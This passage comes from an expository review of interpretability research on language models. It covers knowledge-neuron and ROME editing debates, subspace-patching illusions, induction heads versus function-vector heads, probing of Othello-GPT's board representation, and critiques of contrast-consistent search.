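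They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered the same number of random neurons. Random neurons are a lenient control, because editing a neuron that is barely active on the prompt has little effect on the output. Neurons matched for activity would have been a stricter control.

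Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on a grammatical rule rather than a fact, and it worked just as well. The rule was that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. The search identified the same BERT neuron for every tested pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another neuron for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", which were not used in the search.

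The same intervention made "scattered" less likely. That word is grammatical with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons also had a limited effect, overturning at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

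After a ROME edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In causal tracing, the separation between a middle-layer site and a late site disappeared for grammar and was also absent for many individual facts.

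Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge". ROME's key comes from the activations at the end of a particular name, so an edit keyed to "toothache" would not be expected to affect "tooth pain", and Meng and colleagues had already written that reversing a fact requires a second edit. The failures are what one would expect if MLPs look things up by name, but they count against the broader idea that an edit changes a single stored belief that the model uses however the question is phrased. The low success rates weaken Dai's claim more, since a handful of neurons that usually cannot change the answer are at most part of the mechanism.

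### A patch that switches on a dormant direction

Because features may be directions rather than single neurons, researchers began to patch one direction at a time. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a search can appear to succeed in a part of the network that plays no role in the behaviour.

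Their argument can be illustrated with a layer whose activation has only two coordinates. The first is 1 when the input has some feature and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The activation is therefore (1, 0) with the feature and (−1, 0) without it, and the layer doesn't affect the output in either case.

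To patch along a direction v of length one, the experimenter measures how far each activation extends along v, and shifts the target activation by the difference:

patched = target + (v·source − v·target) v.

In one example, v = (1, 1)/√2, the source is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0). The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2v = (1, 1) to the target gives (0, 1). Coordinate 2 is now 1, a value it never has on an ordinary input, and the output changes.

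| What the experimenter patches | Resulting activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | (1, 0) | None |
| Coordinate 2 | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | None |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Yes |

If coordinate 2 pushes the output in the right direction, the patched network behaves as though the feature had changed. An experimenter who tried only the last row would conclude that the layer carries the feature to the output. A search that rewards changes in the output will tend to find this row.

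Real MLPs can easily contain both ingredients. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that feed into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect later computation. Many of these still vary with the input, as coordinate 1 does.

Makelov and colleagues found the pattern in GPT-2 small on a task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They measured the model's preference for the right name as a difference in logits, then calculated how much of that preference each patch removed. Patching one direction in the layer 8 MLP removed 46.7%, but only 13.5% after they dropped the part of the direction that later layers cannot use. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing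 it, and still removed 127.5% after they reduced the direction in a similar way.

As a null baseline, they also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, searched for a direction in the random layer, and added the change that patching produced there to the real layer's output. This direction had an even stronger effect than the one found in the trained MLP, so the result in layer 8 did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

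### Why an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact

The two-coordinate layer also shows that a rank-one edit can connect existing information to the output. The layer's output weights are (0, 1), so it outputs 0 whether the activation is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the weights makes them (1, 1), and the outputs become 1 and −1. Coordinate 1 already differed between the two inputs, but it had no effect on the output until the edit gave it a nonzero weight.

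ROME needs much the same conditions. The neurons must respond differently to "Space Needle" than to other subjects, and some output vector at that layer must be able to steer the model to "Paris". Both conditions can hold even if the layer played no part in producing the original answer, "Seattle".

Makelov and colleagues checked the connection in GPT-2 XL. They first searched for directions that would swap the answers to two factual prompts. The patches again worked, but they stopped working when the researchers removed the part of each direction that later layers cannot use. They then approximated each of several ROME edits by an intervention on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions were very similar to the edits. Removing the part that later layers cannot use reduced the interventions' rewrite scores to less than 0.001.

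That gives a mechanism for Hase's puzzling result. The explanation covers layers just above the ones Meng's team identified, and leaves open whether edits at layer 18 work the same way. Makelov and colleagues do not consider such edits defective, because an edit is meant to change the model. However, a successful edit does not show that the layer held the fact beforehand.

### Illusion or discovery

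Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these directions reflect how a network really represents things. They say activations naturally vary along dimensions that the network's next step ignores, so even a correct direction will usually include some of that variation. In their view, finding a weaker effect after removing it does not prove the direction false.

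Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which gives back x. Both groups treat the direction of the third number, (0, 0, 1), as the correct one for x. Makelov and colleagues call (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory, although patching along either direction has the same effect. Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to the correct direction, keeping only the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along this part raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, while the full direction raises it to 5. The correct direction therefore kept 20% of its effect and would count as an illusion under this test.

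The 20% loss depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues used (0, 0.4, 0.2) as it stands, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, as Makelov's code did. Rescaling removes the loss and gives an output of 5, although a footnote in the reply predicts a larger loss. But the illusory direction then gives 5 as well, because the usable parts of the two directions are the same vector once rescaled. The test therefore cannot distinguish the correct direction from the illusory one in this network, so Wu and colleagues have a point, though not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that a rotation of the hidden layer's axes makes the illusory direction look like the correct one.

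In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The direction in the layer 8 MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that the measure based on logits can reach about 50% when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov responds that models spread such signals over several components, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse the model's answer. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they got nearly the same numbers, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the remaining dispute is over how to describe the results.

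On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted that way may only insert one particular answer, which is a good reason to doubt that the directions show anything general about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The objection does little to weaken the argument about editing, because ROME also fits its new value to a single fact.

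Makelov and colleagues describe the rival reading, in which the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the feature and normally cancel out, and a patch might disturb one of them. In the two-coordinate layer, these would be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each varies with the feature, and since they affect the output with opposite signs, the total is zero. This describes the same layer in different coordinates, so the two readings predict the same result for every patch inside it, and only evidence from outside the layer can favour one of them.

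The most direct evidence would come from ordinary text. If the model uses two directions that cancel, some inputs should change one without the other, moving coordinate 2 away from 0 without any intervention. If no such inputs appear in a large sample, the path is dormant and the patch has created a mechanism that the model doesn't use. If training built the directions, a trained layer should also give stronger effects than a random one, but in the one comparison that Makelov's team made, the random layer's effects were stronger. For facts, the search would have to use many pairs, and the direction it found would have to change the answers to facts not used in the search. A direction that passed all of these tests would be a discovery in Wu's sense. On present evidence, the layer 8 direction looks like a product of the search, mainly because of the random-weight result.

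## Induction heads and learning from examples, 2022–2025

A language model can use its prompt as well as facts stored in its weights. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo", because the two examples show that the task is to name the capital. In this process, called in-context learning, the model's predictions improve with the text it has processed so far, while its weights stay the same. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed that one type of attention head, the induction head, might account for most of this ability in models of every size. Induction heads exist and copy as the researchers described, but in large models another type of head matters more for learning a task from examples.

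### How an induction head copies

Suppose a novel mentions "the Dursleys", which the model splits into the tokens "Durs" and "leys". When "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to "leys", the token that followed it the first time, and raises its logit. The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

The rule takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the first "leys" also carries "Durs". The second, the induction head itself, attends to positions where this copied information matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues had worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs, and other researchers later tested it in a small model by causal scrubbing, a systematic form of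 resampling ablation.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and must raise that token's logit. Because the sequence is random, the model can't be relying on a phrase it has memorised.

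### The evidence in 2022

To measure in-context learning, Olsson's team compared the model's loss late and early in a text. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Later papers call the measure the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500.

In 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, the team found that this difference rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change occurred in ordinary one-layer models, where one head cannot follow another.

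The team then altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating heads one at a time indicated that induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference.

The team had no ablations for its largest models, so it relied on the timing, the similarity to small models, and examples of induction heads that did more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one such head matched words across English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on correct lines. The team suggested that such heads follow a looser rule, in which A and B need only resemble the earlier tokens.

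Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also named a rival hypothesis, that the jump might mark the point when a model first learns to combine layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

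Olsson's team found that, after the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. This should have raised more doubt about the measure. Large models were already known to be much better at few-shot learning, or picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, so the measure could hardly be tracking that ability. The team knew that "in-context learning" could refer to either the loss difference or few-shot learning, and chose the loss because it did not depend on a particular selection of tasks.

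Crosbie and Shutova (2024) applied the claim to few-shot learning in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ablated the 1% and 3% of heads that best matched the induction pattern and, as a control, random heads from the same layers. Removing the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing the random heads.

### Function-vector heads

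Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that a model's activations contain a compact encoding of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's activations can make it produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt. The heads that produce these vectors are called function-vector heads. They suggest a different explanation of few-shot learning, in which the model uses the examples to identify the task and does not need to copy an answer.

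Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, using 45 tasks. Their induction score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. For a head a,

S_I(a) = Σᵢ (attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁),

averaged over 1,000 sequences and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

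The function-vector score is based on an intervention. The experimenter first averages the head's output over normal prompts for a task, giving ā, then shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. The score is the gain in support for the correct answer y when ā replaces the head's output on the shuffled prompt p̃:

S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y].

Averaging over the normal prompts blurs the output of a head that copies one particular word, because the prompts have different answers. It preserves the output of a head that signals "name the capital", because that output is similar every time.

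In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Yet the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

### Ablation with exclusion

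This correlation can distort an ordinary ablation. The largest Pythia model in the study has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. An experimenter who removes the top 10% by induction score, about 100 heads, is likely to remove many of the top function-vector heads as well, and any damage could be due to those. Yin and Steinhardt's solution was ablation with exclusion:

1. Give every head both scores.
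2. Protect the top 2% of heads by function-vector score.
3. Rank the remaining heads by induction score and choose the top n.
4. Mean-ablate the chosen heads, using averages over the task data.
5. Measure few-shot accuracy and compare it with the accuracy after removing n random heads.
6. Repeat with the roles reversed, protecting the top induction heads and removing function-vector heads.

They calculated function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on the other 19, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. When the top function-vector heads were kept, however, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss of accuracy when the top induction heads were kept. The difference in effect between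 the two types grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, their effects were similar.

This comparison favours function-vector heads to some extent, because they are chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are chosen only by where they attend. Protecting the top function-vector heads from removal might therefore leave little effect to find. But a head that helps by copying a particular word would usually have a low function-vector score, so it would still be removed. The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, meaning the model has to generate an answer instead of extracting it from the input, and copying is of limited use in those tasks.

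The overlap may not fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's result either, because they removed at most 3% of heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found little or no overlap among the top 2%.

### What the two measures capture

The ranking reversed on the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as model size increased. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that their findings differed from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. In their smallest models, removing either type of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. That fits poorly with Olsson's evidence, which was strongest in small models, though the two studies used different models and ablation procedures.

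*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated ablation with exclusion at the 3-billion-parameter scale. It compared an ordinary model, one grown during training by duplicating layers, and one that runs the same block of layers twice. All three showed the same split between the measures. Induction heads mattered more for few-shot performance in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so their importance also depends on how the model is built.

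Their results also show a weakness in the token-loss difference. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that adds 0.5 to both losses leaves the difference unchanged, while one that adds 0.1 to the first and 0.3 to the second halves it, despite doing less damage at both positions. Kapl and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed 9% of the ordinary model's heads. Removing function-vector heads did more damage, even late in the text, but that damage levelled off early, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A large effect on the token-loss difference therefore doesn't show that induction heads matter most for predicting late tokens.

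Researchers have narrowed the original claim. Induction heads copy repeated text and help explain why loss falls over the course of a text, but they are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large ordinary models. Olsson's team had claimed less than many later readers assumed. They measured loss, and wrote only that induction heads "might" account for most in-context learning in large models.

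### Whether function-vector heads need induction heads first

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which then declined. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction, but there were hardly any function-vector heads early in training that could have done so.

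They offered two conjectures. The first, which they preferred, is that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. It does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that the heads that seem to change type combine induction with something else, and their induction score falls as the other function grows. This does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance so much. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads appeared, so induction may have driven the early gains.

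If models must learn induction before they can learn from a few examples, preventing induction should also prevent few-shot learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, they excluded from the training loss every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair (31.7% of all tokens), so the model gained nothing directly from predicting those tokens.

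| Result at the end of training | Ordinary model | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Choosing the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with no example sharing the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Copying became much worse, but the abstractive tasks did not, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered for those tasks. Excluding the same number of tokens at random barely affected copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the reduction in training data alone does not explain the result. In the ordinary model, the sudden jump in the token-loss difference disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that could not be copied. These results are good evidence against a strict version of the stepping-stone conjecture. A weaker version is still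 possible, because some induction remained in the altered model and may have been enough to help.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found evidence, by contrast, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. They identified the training samples that most encouraged induction heads to form, many of them repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML. Removing these samples delayed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, and in-context learning changed in the same direction each time. However, the retrained models had only 14 to 160 million parameters, and induction heads may matter more in models of that size. The samples could also have affected in-context learning without acting through induction heads.

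A head can also keep contributing to copying after its induction score falls. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked three models with about 1 billion active parameters and found that many early induction heads later lost the induction pattern. Some came to attend mainly to the first token and no longer contributed to copying. Others switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a different step in the same process. Removing one of these heads lowered copying accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, even though it had completely lost its induction pattern. Ablating only the heads with the highest induction scores therefore leaves part of the copying mechanism intact, which could lead researchers to underestimate the mechanism's importance.

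### Whether function vectors are a form of induction

Function-vector heads may not be a single type either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied candidate heads in three Pythia models on two artificial rule-learning tasks and found that some supported the correct answer while others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing both groups barely changed the average preference for the correct answer, so that test alone would have suggested that none of the heads mattered.

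The two accounts may also be linked. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) described symbolic induction heads, which continue an abstract pattern such as ABA instead of repeating particular tokens. They suggested that the output of these heads can be seen as function vectors. If so, a broader account of induction could cover both types of head, in line with Olsson's earlier, looser matching rule.

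*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the link in the language model Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector for the ABA rule to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, and a vector for ABB raised it from 11% to 89%. If the vectors contain everything the symbolic induction heads supply, then removing those heads afterwards should not lower accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 89% for ABB, so that vector fully replaced the heads' contribution. It fell to 65% for ABA, so that vector replaced only part of it.

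## Board positions and truth read from activations, 2022–2026

Function vectors are one example of reading something abstract, in this case a task, from a model's activations. Around the same time, researchers reported that probes could read a whole board position, or whether a statement is true. The probes scored well in both cases, so researchers disputed which variable the probes detected.

### A language model trained on Othello

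In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of the squares played in each game. The model never receives the board or the rules, and a disc's current colour depends on every move that has flipped it since it was placed.

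After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02% when Li's team left every game that opened at square C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

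They also tested whether the model uses this representation. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

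### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but relabeled each square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty. With these labels, a linear probe worked almost perfectly. They intervened by adding the probe's direction for the desired label to the residual stream.

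| Probe | Squares misclassified at the best layer | Errors after flipping a disc | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 25.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 1.3% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| No intervention | – | 2.72 | 2.73 |

The first linear probes failed because a disc's color is not a linear function of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + c. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, so no threshold can separate both black scores from both white ones. A probe with a hidden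 layer can compute whether m and t are equal, so the nonlinear step that Li's team attributed to the model probably took place in the probe.

Li's intervention could not have revealed that the model labels discs "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. The player to move is fixed at any one position, so turning a white disc black also turns "yours" into "mine" (or the reverse), and both accounts predict the same new legal moves. The evidence for the relative labels is that a single direction per label and square is enough, and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

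The finding that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation has held up, but the claim that the representation has no simple linear form has not. Strictly speaking, colour is still encoded nonlinearly, and Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They attribute the original error to the researchers' preconceptions, since black and white seem the obvious labels to a person looking at a board.

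In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the basic result to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout without labels, with up to 99% accuracy.

### One general rule or many local ones

The fact that the model represents the board doesn't show how it computes the board. Nanda's team found an early hint that it doesn't use a single process. From about move 30, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, increasingly so towards the end of the game. Yet editing the model's representation of the board after move 30 still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The team suggested that the model has several circuits for the same task.

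Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the model combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron roughly follows the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the model then reaches the correct answer only in later layers. They also found 610 neurons that detect patterns making a particular move legal, almost without error. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the game's 1,036 such patterns. They called their report interim and said they couldn't rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules.

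Readers of the post questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. Working out the board move by move can take up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is complete only in late layers, and the early layers at the next position can't read from those. Any solution that fits in this network therefore has to run many checks in parallel. Those checks would arguably be an algorithm if a short description could generate them all, but nobody has yet supplied such a description.

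Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the local rules more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron with the board state as input. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then ablated the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a square legal, and compared positions where that pattern applied with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the central 4×4 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. The model therefore uses these rule-based neurons, but in most cases it could still predict the move without them. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that update ownership across the whole board and don't follow local rules. The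 evidence for local rules looks strong for choosing legal moves, but weaker for tracking flips.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used behaviour to test whether Othello models rely on the board. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and examined the predictions for new games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often give different labels to different positions. The Othello models instead generalised according to which moves were legal next. This is compatible with the probe results, because a network can encode the full board and still generalise on new tasks using only the distinction it was trained to predict. But "the model has learned the board" is too broad a description of how the model will use the board.

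The training data also matter. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the model trained on random games put at most about 7% of its probability on illegal moves, peaking at move 58. The paper also describes earlier tests by Vafa's team on a version trained on championship games. That version could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. Li's team had found that a nonlinear probe misread only 9.4% of squares in their own championship model, so a model can be brittle even when a probe reads its board fairly accurately.

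### Contrast-consistent search

A program can compute the correct label for every square in Othello, but nobody has such labels for what a language model knows, as opposed to what people believe or what the model writes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

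Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question answered "Yes" and x⁻ is the same question answered "No". The researchers record the activations for both, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect the final word. They then train a linear probe to output a probability p that each text is true, by minimising

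loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises low confidence. If a probe output 0.5 for everything, the first term would be zero but the second would be 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns's team put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The team argued that truth has a consistency structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

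### Why any feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is wrong. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. When h is 1, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the loss is

[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0.

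When h is 0, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the loss is again zero, its minimum. A probe for letter counts therefore achieves the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Any trained probe can be changed to give any other classification of the questions without changing its loss, by replacing each of its two outputs, p, with 1 − p on every question where the probe and the other classification disagree. This holds exactly for a symmetrised version of the loss but not for the original, which slightly favours low probabilities. Farquhar's team also used the symmetrised version in their experiments.

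The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but a linear probe may not be able to compute those functions from real activations. The probe must give opposite answers to the two texts in a pair, even though the property h is the same for both. It therefore has to read a combination of h and the answer word, just as colour in Othello combines ownership and turn. A linear probe can do this only if the network has already computed that combination, and experiments are needed to test whether networks do.

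### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar's team randomly added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the contrast-consistent probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, chance level. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and others made neither distinction. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

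Real datasets rarely contain such an odd marker, so the next experiment inserted an opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately mislabeling those about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but were accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation) and clustering, still mostly gave the correct topic.

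Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in their second experiment may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than follow Alice's opinion, as their own interpretation holds. Either way, it isn't detecting the model's knowledge about the review.

The consistency loss also seems to contribute little. Contrast-consistent search agreed with principal component analysis, which doesn't use consistency, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. More likely, Burns got those results because truth happened to be the most prominent remaining difference in those datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weakness similarly: subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the paired texts, and the method then relies on the next most salient difference being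 knowledge. Burns's accuracy figures still hold, but the argument that the loss picks out knowledge has been refuted.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Farquhar's distractors show that a probe can find the wrong thing, but not how to judge a probe's score on ordinary data. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but a probe might also succeed because the input reveals the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with two reference points.

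Let T be the property being predicted, I the full input and O a simple description of it, such as the letter combinations in a name. The floor is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O alone, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the fraction of it that the probe recovers:

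score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variation.

The ceiling matters because a probe's score can fall when the data become less informative, even if the network is no worse at using them. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The normalised score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

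### The Othello probes re-examined

For Othello, Garg's main floor uses which squares have been played, by whom and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc had ever been flipped. It predicts black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for these labels reached 0.74, so

score = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

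The probe did worse than a predictor that ignores flipping, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model computes flips. Part of the gap arose because the probe was linear and the predictor was more flexible. When Garg made both linear, the floor fell to 0.76, but the score was still negative, at −0.07, which supports the same conclusion.

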